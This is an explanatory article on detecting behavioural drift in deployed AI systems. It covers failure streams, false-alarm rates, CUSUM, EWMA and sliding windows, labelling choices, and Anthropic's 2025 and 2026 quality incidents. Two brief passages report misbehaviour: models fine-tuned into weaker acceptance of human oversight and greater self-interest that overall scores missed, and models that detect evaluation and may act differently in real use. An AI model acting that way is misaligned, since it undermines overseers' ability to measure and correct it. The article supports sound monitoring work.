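# Detecting behavioural drift in deployed AI systems with windowed monitoring

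## What behavioural drift is and how a monitor is judged

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how a deployed AI system behaves. The system starts to fail more often, or fails about as often but in different ways. Operators look for drift by recording the outcome of each interaction and comparing recent outcomes with a baseline, which is a past period or a fixed value that represents normal behaviour. An average over the whole history is a poor measure of drift because it can hide a recent change. If an assistant fails in 2% of its first 100,000 conversations and then in 4% of the next 1,000, its lifetime average rises only to 2.02%.

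A monitor is often the only warning operators get that a system's behaviour has changed. Many operators build on another company's language model (a program that generates text in reply to a prompt). Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update their models without changing the names. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, reports a dramatic change in behaviour through the same OpenAI interface between mid-August and early October.

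Monitoring starts from a failure stream, a time-ordered record of interactions, each marked as a failure or a success or given a score. For example, a reviewer might mark an online shop's support assistant after each conversation, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the first twelve marks might read 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0. The failure rate is the probability that a conversation at a given time fails, which can't be observed directly. Two failures in twelve give an estimate of 17%, but the true rate could plausibly be 5% or 30%.

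So a stream can look worse this week than last although nothing has changed. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, excludes random noise from drift for exactly this reason, since the source that generates the data is still the same. *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of language models, gives an idea of how much noise to expect. Between 17 and 31 August 2026 every model's accuracy moved from day to day, most of all for two DeepSeek models, and no model had a consistent upward or downward trend. (Two weeks is too short to rule out a slow one.)

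### Sudden, gradual, temporary and recurring changes

Drift takes several forms, and most of them appear in one month of chatbot data. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) gave five chatbot configurations the same two questionnaires twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, using their consumer interfaces. The chatbots scored 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms, so the data are a series of scores with no right answers. Three of the services changed during the study.

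Mistral's chatbot changed suddenly on 27 September, when the provider moved the account to a new interface. Its average comment on a presidential action went from 31 characters to 90, its confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and both stayed near the new level for the rest of the month. A user would have noticed little more than a renamed option. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen et al., 2025) found similar sudden changes on three dates in autumn 2024. The one on 2 October, in GPT-4o's answers, came from a switch to a newer version of that model.

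On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgments. Its share of "no effect" scores, normally 2.5% or less, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other. From 22 September it answered as usual again, and Vasilyev does not know why. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date than usual for the end of its training data on six days, and its comments on those days were about 16% longer. Both the date and the comment length returned to normal on the one day that interrupted this run.

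Gradual change is harder to see. Žliobaitė distinguishes two forms. In the first, an old and a new source both supply data for a while, with the new one's share growing, as when a provider sends 5% of traffic to a new model version, then 20%, then all of it. She points out that the few early cases from the new source are easy to mistake for noise. In the second, which she calls incremental, the change happens in many steps, each too small to notice.

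Recurring change can also follow a regular schedule. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no significant long-run trend over the 6,930 answers, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in average performance, with a swing of 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect server load is the cause. They tested only one model on one task, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Researchers disagree over whether such rhythms count as drift. Žliobaitė excludes seasonal patterns whose timing is known with certainty, while *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists the seasonal return of old distributions as a form of drift. Under either definition, a monitor that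 compares Sunday night with Monday morning can raise an alarm when there has been no lasting change.

Whether a change counts as lasting depends on the length of the record. Five days of unusual behaviour are a small part of a year of data, but a support assistant that handles 1,000 conversations a day has 5,000 in that time, enough for a monitor to detect the change and for the change to harm customers.

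### A change in the system or in its inputs

The older machine-learning term "concept drift" describes a related problem, a change over time in the data that a predictive model has to deal with. Žliobaitė traces the term to Schlimmer and Granger in 1986. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual division between "virtual" and "real" drift. Virtual drift is a change in $p(X)$, the mix of inputs $X$, and detecting it does not require labels. Real drift is a change in $p(y|X)$, the relation between the inputs and the correct label $y$, and detecting it typically takes labelled data.

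Behavioural drift requires a similar distinction between a system that has changed and one that now receives different requests. Suppose the support assistant fails on 2% of delivery questions and 10% of refund disputes, and disputes make up 10% of its traffic. Its failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. Then the shop ships a faulty batch and disputes rise to 40% of traffic. The failure rate becomes 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, although the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before. A model update that raised failures on delivery questions from 2% to about 4.7%, with the traffic unchanged, would produce the same overall failure rate.

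Žliobaitė argues that the distinction between real and virtual drift is not essential in practice. That may be fair for a predictor whose owner will retrain it in either case, but it is less convincing for a support desk, where drift caused by an update calls for a rollback but drift caused by a faulty batch of goods does not. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) warns that, for classifiers, a change in the inputs alone may trigger false alarms and adaptation that uses resources unnecessarily. One way to tell the two kinds of drift apart is to keep the inputs fixed. Vasilyev sent the same questions every day and varied only their order, so a lasting jump in the answers points to a change in the service.

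### False alarms and detection delay

A monitor reduces the failure stream to a running statistic and raises an alarm when that statistic crosses a threshold. An alarm when nothing has changed is a false alarm. Someone has to investigate each one, and after enough of them people stop investigating. Detection delay is the number of interactions, or the time, between a change and the alarm. Users keep running into the fault during this delay.

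The standard measure of false alarms is the average run length, or ARL: the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau],$$

where $\tau$ is the number of observations up to the alarm and the subscript says that the change never comes. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe it as the "lifespan" of a monitor until someone has to reset it. They compare ARL and expected delay with the two classical errors of a statistical test, the false positive and the false negative. If the chance of a false alarm is the same value α at every observation, given that none has come yet, the ARL is 1/α, as *Novel semi-metrics for multivariate change point analysis and anomaly detection* (2019) notes.

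At 1,000 conversations a day, an ARL of 10,000 means a false alarm every ten days on average. But with a constant α of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% on the first day and 63% by the tenth. Some statisticians therefore prefer to limit the probability of any false alarm, though this often means a longer delay, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026).

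A crude monitor shows why fewer false alarms should mean a longer delay. Suppose an assistant normally fails in 2% of conversations, and someone counts failures in batches of 100 conversations, with an alarm at four. Chance alone produces four or more failures in 14% of batches, so the ARL is about 700 conversations. If the failure rate doubles at the start of a batch, the alarm comes after 175 conversations on average. With batches of 1,000 and an alarm at 30 failures, chance triggers the alarm in about 2% of batches, and the ARL is close to 50,000 conversations. But no alarm can come before the thousandth conversation. Waiting longer delays the alarm but gathers enough evidence to make chance a poor explanation for the failures.

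Better methods than batch counting face the same trade-off between fast detection and false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, with random variation ten times as large as the rise. The change is not visible in a plot of the data. CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of evidence for a change, detects it after 60 observations with a threshold of 2. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted to the change sooner, but it had already raised a false alarm at observation 112.

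They also give the rate of exchange. For independent observations and a large ARL, the shortest achievable delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the ARL divided by $D$, a measure of how far the distribution after the change differs from the one before (its Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a failure rate that goes from 2% to 4%,

$$D = 0.04\ln\frac{0.04}{0.02} + 0.96\ln\frac{0.96}{0.98} \approx 0.0079.$$

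Making false alarms ten times rarer then adds only about ln(10)/0.0079, or 290 conversations, to the delay. For a rise from 2% to 3%, $D$ is 0.0022 and the same improvement adds roughly 1,000 conversations, so the added delay depends heavily on the size of the change one wants to catch.

A monitor can also miss a change altogether, which mean delay can hide. Cerqueira and colleagues count an alarm as correct only if it falls inside an acceptable window, which closes a set number of observations after the change is complete. They compute delay only over detected changes, so they insist on reporting it with the share of changes detected. A monitor that catches one change in ten, each time within 50 conversations, has a mean delay of at most 50 conversations but is close to useless because it misses 90% of changes.

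### Raising an alarm now, or dating the change later

All of this concerns online detection, in which the monitor processes data as they arrive and determines at each point whether to raise an alarm. Offline analysis uses a finished record to determine whether something changed and when. Because it has data from before and after the change, it usually dates the change more accurately, but it comes too late to limit the damage.

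To confirm the Mistral step, Vasilyev worked offline and compared the 14 days before it with the 16 days starting from it. On five of his eight measures, the range of daily values after the switch did not overlap the range before it. An online monitor on 28 September would have had two days of data since the switch.

Testing for a change in hindsight can mislead. Anyone who picks the five strangest days in a record and then tests whether they are strange will get an impressive result, even if nothing changed. Vasilyev had found the Opus episode by looking at the data, so he tested a split that he had not chosen that way. He compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September with all days from the release onward. This put four ordinary days into the "unusual" group and weakened the contrast, but eleven of his twelve measures still differed at the 5% level.

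### The case for treating language models as a process

Most of the theory above comes from factories, sensors and signal processing. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that it should also be used in running language models. Yao Xie, a statistician at the Georgia Institute of Technology, co-wrote the 2021 survey that supplied the simulated example. She argues that researchers usually judge a language model one answer at a time, whereas a deployed model produces a long series of interactions that depend on each other. For example, a customer who gets a wrong answer writes back, the wrong answer becomes part of the next prompt, and another failure follows. Tools and search results feed back in the same way.

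She would therefore record each interaction as a triple, $X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t)$: the prompt with its context, the response, and whatever feedback came from the user or a tool. From this record the operator computes a score $Z_t$ for the property that matters, such as accuracy or the handling of dangerous requests. The alarm time is

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t) > b\},$$

which is the first moment at which a detection statistic $W_t$, computed from all scores so far, exceeds a threshold $b$. The operator sets $b$ to keep false alarms rare under normal behaviour. After an alarm the options run from recalibration and human review to switching a feature off.

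If this dependence means that failures tend to arrive in bunches, four in a batch of 100 are less surprising than the 14% above implies, and a threshold that assumes independent outcomes will give more false alarms than its ARL implies. Xie therefore proposes looking for a change in how the score behaves given what came before it. She also considers more sources of change than the concept-drift literature does, including the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy as well as the incoming prompts.

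Her article is a position paper, written as an invited discussion for *The American Statistician*, and contains no experiments. The premise looks sound, since the records of Vasilyev and of Cen and colleagues show the abrupt shifts she has in mind. She argues that sequential alarms would catch such shifts soon enough to be useful, at a tolerable rate of false alarms, but she does not test this.

### Two families of methods

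Change-point detection, the family of methods that includes CUSUM, is used to decide whether a number such as the failure rate or an average score has changed, and when. Pattern mining looks for changes in the kinds of events, by searching recent failures for features that have become more common than in the baseline.

The two can give different results for the same stream. Suppose the support assistant has 20 failures per 1,000 conversations, two of which are invented refund policies. A month later it still has 20 failures per 1,000, but 12 are invented policies and the other kinds have become rarer. A change-point detector that watches only the failure rate would miss this change, even though invented policies are six times as common. Kaplan found this with two small open models, in which he induced drift by training them further on subtly harmful advice. In a preliminary run over seven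 dimensions of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although two of the dimensions, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, had clearly shifted.

Mining searches broadly but raises false alarms, because among thousands of candidate patterns some will always have grown by chance. Change-point detection tracks a single number and can guarantee a definite ARL, but somebody has to choose that number in advance. Zhou and colleagues try to combine the breadth of mining with the guarantee of change-point detection. Their monitor repeatedly updates its hypothesis about what has changed, places a notional bet on each hypothesis, and raises an alarm when the winnings pass a threshold. In one version, a language model writes the hypotheses as plain-language concepts, so the alarm comes with a candidate description of the change. On three real datasets, one of them from an AI system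 that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

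## Recording a stream of outcomes in which a change can show

Change-point detection and pattern mining both work from the failure stream, so neither can find a change that the stream does not contain. Before running any statistics, an operator has to decide what counts as one interaction, what counts as a failure, who marks the failures, and how many interactions to mark. Operators have little settled practice to follow. At three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran in 2025, participants said it is often unclear what to monitor and how (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

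### The unit and the definition of a failure

Each recorded outcome can describe a single response, a session (one whole conversation) or a task (the job the user wanted done, which may take several sessions). This choice alone can change the failure rate several-fold. If each response independently has a 2% probability of failing, then 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, of six-response sessions contain at least one failure.

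A failed response doesn't always spoil the task. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edits files by writing a patch, and when the patch is faulty the surrounding software prompts the model to try again. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes reports of the model deleting and re-creating the file instead. The result is still right unless something interrupts the agent after the deletion. Other faults depend on what happened earlier in the session. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and the team's tests confirmed that performance falls as the number of summaries in a session grows.

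An operator who marks responses and stores a session identifier with each can work out the session failures later, whereas one who marks only sessions cannot recover the responses. (Responses from one session are not independent evidence, which matters when setting alarm thresholds.)

The definition of a failure should be narrow enough that two reviewers would usually give the same mark. "States a refund policy that the shop does not have" is narrow enough, but "bad answer" is too vague. Several narrow marks per conversation are more useful than one broad mark because they also record the mix of failures. If the definition changes, someone has to re-mark a sample of old conversations under the new one. Otherwise the record will show a step caused by the new definition rather than by the system.

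### Who marks the failures

User reports take almost no effort to collect, but there are few of them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, where developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The people who respond are also unusual. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected pop-up surveys to reach only unhappy users.

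The bias in user feedback depends on how the feedback is collected. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of the thumbs ratings users gave Claude in October 2024 were positive. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the mood of each developer's next message, and found about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. An operator who switched from thumbs ratings to mood classification would see measured approval drop sharply even if the assistant had not changed.

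Trends within one channel are more informative, but their cause can still be unclear. The positive share of Claude's ratings fell to 73.4% in November 2024. With 42,857 ratings in each month's data, the fall is too large to be chance, but it could have happened because different users were giving ratings rather than because Claude had become worse.

Using a model to infer users' moods gave a signal on about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as the buttons did, and human reviewers agreed with the model in 75% of checked cases. However, this signal measures satisfaction, and a user may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a wrong one.

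Automatic checks, such as whether code compiles or an English answer contains Chinese characters, can cover every response at little cost. They find only the faults that somebody thought of in advance. For anything that takes judgment, operators increasingly use a judge, a model that scores another system's outputs. Its mistakes make a real change look smaller. If $\theta$ is the true failure rate, $t$ the share of real failures that the judge flags and $f$ the share of good responses that it flags by mistake, the judge reports a failure rate of

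$$q = f + (t - f)\,\theta.$$

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's rate. For a judge with $t$ = 80% and $f$ = 5%, a doubling of the true rate from 2% to 4% raises the judge's rate from 6.5% to 8%, an increase of less than a quarter. Solving the equation for $\theta$ corrects the estimated failure rate but does not recover the evidence lost to the judge's errors. Those errors reduce the divergence $D$, which governs the shortest achievable delay, from 0.0079 to 0.0017, so detection takes about four and a half times as many conversations.

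The correction also requires values for $t$ and $f$, which must be estimated from conversations that both the judge and humans have marked. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that more judge labels cannot remove the uncertainty in these two values, and that a small gap between them magnifies the effect of that uncertainty. At a 2% failure rate, 200 human-marked conversations contain about four failures, far too few to estimate $t$. High overall accuracy doesn't show that a judge can detect failures, since a judge that passed every conversation would be right 98% of the time.

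Judges may do worst on the cases that matter most. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took real conversations in which a user had complained and collected pairs of revised answers, only one of which had fixed the problem. A strong judge preferred the right answer in 34% of cases for one model's revisions and 54% for another's. These percentages are shaky because a model also decided which answer had fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). On artificial errors, where the kappa was 0.81, the judge chose correctly in only 55% of cases for the stronger revising model and 81% for the other.

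### How many to mark, and how late the marks arrive

Suppose reviewers can mark 50 of the support assistant's 1,000 daily conversations without error, and the operator accepts one false alarm in 200 days, which is one per 10,000 marked conversations. If the failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the shortest achievable delay is roughly ln(10,000)/0.0079, or nearly 1,200 marked conversations, which takes the reviewers 23 days. The judge described above marks all 1,000 conversations a day. For the same frequency of false alarms, it needs about 7,000 conversations, or a week's traffic. So a mediocre judge that marks all traffic can detect the change sooner than perfect reviewers who mark 5% of it, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

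Reviewers should draw their sample at random. They should also read suspicious conversations, but keep the marks for those in a separate record, because the failure rate among those conversations depends on the filter that selected them.

Some marks arrive late. A customer may not discover that the AI system invented a refund policy until the refund fails to arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of fraudulent chargebacks, which take weeks to confirm. The estimated failure rate only lags if the delay is unrelated to the outcome, but it is also wrong if failures and successes come to light at different speeds.

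For example, suppose half of all failures are marked within a day of the conversation, and the operator counts every unmarked conversation as a success. Yesterday's failure rate will always appear to be half its true value, so a doubling from 2% to 4% will look like the usual 2%. To correct this, the operator can store the time of each conversation and the time it was marked, then compare yesterday's first-day failures with those of earlier days. The doubling will then show as a rise from 1% to 2%.

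Prati and de Faria propose using the classifier's own probabilities in place of the real labels until those arrive. In their tests, this recovered recall (the share of true cases found) on some real datasets but only partly corrected other measures. The method depends on accurate probabilities, and drift may well make them inaccurate.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of late labels on a simulated classifier that handled 300 cases a day. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm came several steps late, with each step lasting about 1.7 days. The alarm never came when labels were a month late, but the simulation covered only about 33 days, so the detector received almost no labels in that case.

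### Live traffic and repeated tests

The alternative to marking live traffic is to run a fixed test set repeatedly, as *GardenBench* and Vasilyev do. The right or usual answers are already known, so there is no wait for labels. A shift in what users ask for also changes the live failure rate but not the test score.

A test set may miss a change in behaviour because it lacks the kind of task that has started to fail, or because its requests take a different route through the servers from those of real users. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, and may therefore behave differently in real use.

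An operator can reduce the routing problem by running the tests separately on each part of the production system. The Codex team did this in October 2025, after weeks of complaints. Tibo reports that tests on each type of hardware showed slight performance problems on some older machines, which the team took out of service. The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

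### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic in August 2025

Two incidents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show how both kinds of monitoring can fail. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) describes the earlier one.

On 5 August, a routing bug began sending 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

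By then there were two more bugs. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers, which occasionally made models put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious syntax errors in code. This lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) Anthropic also deployed new code for choosing the next word. This exposed a hidden compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the code there on 4 September. It suspected the bug in Opus 3 too, and withdrew the code there on 12 September. It began to deploy a fix for the routing on 4 September.

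Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback. The software developer Willison says in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, so some scepticism was reasonable. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

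Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal the problem either. The company says this was because its tests were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still pass a test that checks only the final result. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

Dilution probably made matters worse. Anthropic has not published failure rates, so the following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a request normally fails 5% of the time and a misrouted one 50% of the time. If a share $a$ of requests is misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by

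$$\Delta = a\,(0.50 - 0.05).$$

The rise is 0.36 percentage points with $a$ = 0.8% and 7.2 points with $a$ = 16%. In 10,000 requests, the early August bug would raise the expected number of failures from 500 to 536, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 22 in either direction. But the bug would be hard to miss if failures were counted separately for each group of servers, because the 80 misrouted requests would have 40 failures instead of 4.

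A nightly test of 500 prompts would probably have missed the misrouting. About four prompts would have reached the wrong servers, causing two extra failures, while random variation alone changes the total by about five. If the test prompts never used the faulty route, there would be no extra failures. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

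The routing bug's apparent reach also depended on whether one counted requests or users. It affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but about 30% of the active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message during the period. After one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there as well, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

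### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes similar problems, but these came from the product built around the models. Customers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the interface look frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company considered this an acceptable trade-off. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The tests had detected the drop in quality, and the dispute was over how large a drop counts as a failure.

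On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion repeated on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing text that precedes each conversation) that limited final answers to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25 words. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

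Anthropic had begun to investigate complaints in early March, but they again looked like normal variation. At first, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the faults. The deletion bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that ran without a break would not have triggered it. Many employees were using a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause.

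The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not say how many tasks that evaluation contained. With 500 tasks and a 70% success rate, chance alone would move the score by about two points, so a 3% drop in one of several evaluations would be weak evidence without the matching complaints.

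One customer found signs of a change without labelling any failures. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her session files, with 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ cautions that Anthropic's account does not verify all her claims. Still, the order of tool calls is easy to record and available immediately.

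### Which slices to record from the start

Each of these six faults was concentrated in part of the traffic. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring, describes this as a general problem, since failures often occur in subsets that overall figures do not reveal. The two incidents suggest which fields an operator should store with every outcome.

| Field | What it would help to isolate |
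|---|---|
| Model version, requested and actual | The compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 |
| Server group, hardware and platform | Misrouted requests and corrupted characters |
| Product version and settings | The lower reasoning effort of 4 March |
| Prompt version | The word limits of 16 April |
| Session, with turn number and idle time | The deletion bug of 26 March and runs of misrouted requests |
| Task type | A change in what users ask for |

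OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a public standard for log fields, includes names for many of these, such as the requested model, the responding model, the agent version and the conversation. It has a field for a prompt's name but none for the prompt's version or for idle time, so operators have to add their own. Operators who build on another company's model usually can't see which servers handled a request, but they can still record the time and whatever version the provider returns.

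These fields are hard to add after an alarm, because each slice needs its own baseline from before the change. The Codex team could compare hourly user retention across model, software build, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription type because its logs already included all of them. To protect privacy, an operator can delete the text of a conversation after a few weeks and keep the mark and the fields for much longer, as long as the fields do not identify the user.

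Finer slices contain less data. A slice with 0.8% of the support assistant's traffic receives eight conversations a day, and some slices will be empty on some days. Prati and de Faria recommend reporting no value for those days, because the usual software defaults of 0 or 1 put artificial steps into the chart. A monitor that tests hundreds of slices will also raise more false alarms unless its thresholds account for the number of slices.

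## Replacing the lifetime average with one that favours recent data

A lifetime average moves slowly after a change because every old outcome counts as much as a new one. Operators can instead average only the most recent W interactions (a sliding window) or use an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), in which each outcome loses a fixed share of its weight each time a new one arrives. Both respond sooner to a sudden rise in failures, but they are also noisier, and the noise can hide a small rise.

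### How quickly each average moves

Write $x_t = 1$ if interaction $t$ fails and $x_t = 0$ if it does not. The EWMA is then a running update,

$$Z_t = (1-\lambda)Z_{t-1} + \lambda x_t,$$

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest outcome. An outcome that is $j$ interactions old has the weight $\lambda(1-\lambda)^j$. With λ = 0.004, the newest conversation makes up 0.4% of the average, and one from 500 conversations ago makes up about 0.05%.

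Suppose the failure rate is $p_0$ for $n$ interactions and $p_1$ from then on. After $m$ more interactions, the expected value of the lifetime average is

$$\frac{np_0 + mp_1}{n+m} = p_0 + \frac{m}{n+m}\,(p_1 - p_0),$$

so it has covered the fraction $m/(n+m)$ of the gap between the two rates. In a sliding window, $m$ of the $W$ outcomes are new, which makes the fraction $m/W$ until new outcomes fill the window, and 1 after that. An EWMA that had settled at $p_0$ closes a share λ of the remaining gap with each update. After $m$ updates it has covered the fraction $1-(1-\lambda)^m$.

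Only the lifetime average depends on $n$, and it responds more slowly the longer the system has been running. Suppose the online shop's support assistant changes after 10,000 conversations, with W = 500 and λ = 0.004. After 500 more conversations, the lifetime average has covered 5% of the gap between the old and new rates, the EWMA 87%, and the window all of it. The EWMA is ahead of the window for roughly the first 400 conversations because a new outcome initially counts for 0.4% of the EWMA and only 0.2% of the window. The window then overtakes it because the EWMA never entirely drops an old outcome.

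### How noisy each average is

If the failure rate is steady at $p$ and the outcomes are independent, a single outcome has variance $p(1-p)$. The lifetime average over $t$ interactions has variance $p(1-p)/t$, and the window has $p(1-p)/W$. For a weighted average, the variance is $p(1-p)$ times the sum of the squared weights. For the EWMA that sum is

$$\lambda^2\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(1-\lambda)^{2j} = \frac{\lambda^2}{1-(1-\lambda)^2} = \frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}.$$

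Frías-Blanco et al. derive the same limit in the supplement to *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding’s Bounds* (2015). The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted observations whose mean would have the same variance, is therefore $(2-\lambda)/\lambda$. For λ = 0.004 it is 499, so this EWMA is about as noisy as a window of 500. Setting λ = 2/(W + 1) gives an effective sample size of exactly W.

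An EWMA that starts from a known rate is less noisy at first than in the long run. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) corrects for this by multiplying the long-run variance by $1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}$ after $t$ updates. With λ = 0.004, this factor reaches 98% after 500 updates. None of these formulas accounts for failures that arrive in bunches, which make the true variances larger.

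Some software uses a "fading factor" α instead of λ. *On evaluating stream learning algorithms* (Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, 2012) describes a version in which the newest outcome has weight 1, the one before it α, the one before that α², and so on, and the average is the weighted sum divided by the total weight. This is an EWMA with λ = 1 − α once enough data have arrived. The total weight approaches 1/(1 − α), or 250 for α = 0.996, but the length of an equivalent window is the effective sample size, which is still 499.

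### A rise from 2% to 6%

Suppose the operator knows that the assistant normally fails in 2% of conversations, and sets a limit for each average three standard deviations above 2%. The standard deviation of the window's average is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98/500}$, or 0.63 percentage points, which puts its limit at 3.88%. The EWMA's limit is almost the same. The lifetime average has a limit of 2.42% after 10,000 conversations, which keeps falling as data accumulate.

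If the failure rate now jumps to 6%, the window's expected value has to climb 1.88 of the 4 points, or 47% of the gap. This takes 0.47 × 500 = 235 conversations. The EWMA gets there when $1 - 0.996^m = 0.47$, after about 160. For the lifetime average, the expected value meets the limit when

$$0.04\,\frac{m}{n+m} = 3\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{n+m}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m = 10.5\sqrt{n+m},$$

which gives about 1,100 conversations. The table adds three variations on the example.

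| Conversations until the expected value reaches the limit | Lifetime average | Window, W = 500 | EWMA, λ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump to 6% after 10,000 conversations | 1,100 | 235 | 160 |
| Jump to 6% after 100,000 conversations | 3,400 | 235 | 160 |
| Jump to 2.5% after 10,000 conversations | 12,600 | never | never |
| Steady climb to 6%, spread over 10,000 conversations, after 10,000 at 2% | 5,100 | 4,950 | 4,950 |

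At 1,000 conversations a day, the EWMA detects the jump to 6% in about four hours, the window in just under six, and the lifetime average in a little over a day. The fault causes 6 extra failures before the EWMA detects it, 9 before the window does, and about 44 before the lifetime average does.

A lifetime average does much worse against a fixed limit, such as a red line on a dashboard. With the line at 3%, the average has to cover a quarter of the gap between the old rate and the new one, so $m/(n+m) = 1/4$ and $m = n/3$. If the change comes after 100,000 conversations, the average needs another 33,000 to reach the line, which is more than a month of traffic. The window could not use the same line, because 3% is only 1.6 of its standard deviations above normal and the window's rate would often cross it by chance.

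All these numbers show when the expected value of the average crosses the limit. They are not mean detection delays, because the actual average fluctuates and may cross earlier or later. The three limits also give different average run lengths. At a steady 2% failure rate, a full window is over its limit about 0.3% of the time, more than twice what the usual normal approximation predicts, because counts of rare failures are skewed. A fair comparison of the monitors would first set their limits to give the same false alarm rate.

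Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues ran the Page–Hinkley test, a standard change detector related to CUSUM, on a classifier's error rate averaged in three ways: over its lifetime, over a sliding window, and with a fading factor. They concluded that fast detection required a sliding window or a fading factor, and that fading factors were faster than windows. The faster detection came with a risk of more false alarms. They add that a fading average has the practical advantage of not having to store the last W outcomes, as a window does.

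### What recency costs

When the failure rate rises from 2% to only 2.5%, the window's expected value rises to 2.5% and stays there, far below the limit of 3.88%. The window will still raise an alarm eventually, since a full window at the new rate has about a 3% chance of exceeding the limit. But that alarm would depend on failures happening to cluster, and until then the assistant could run for a long time with a quarter more failures than before.

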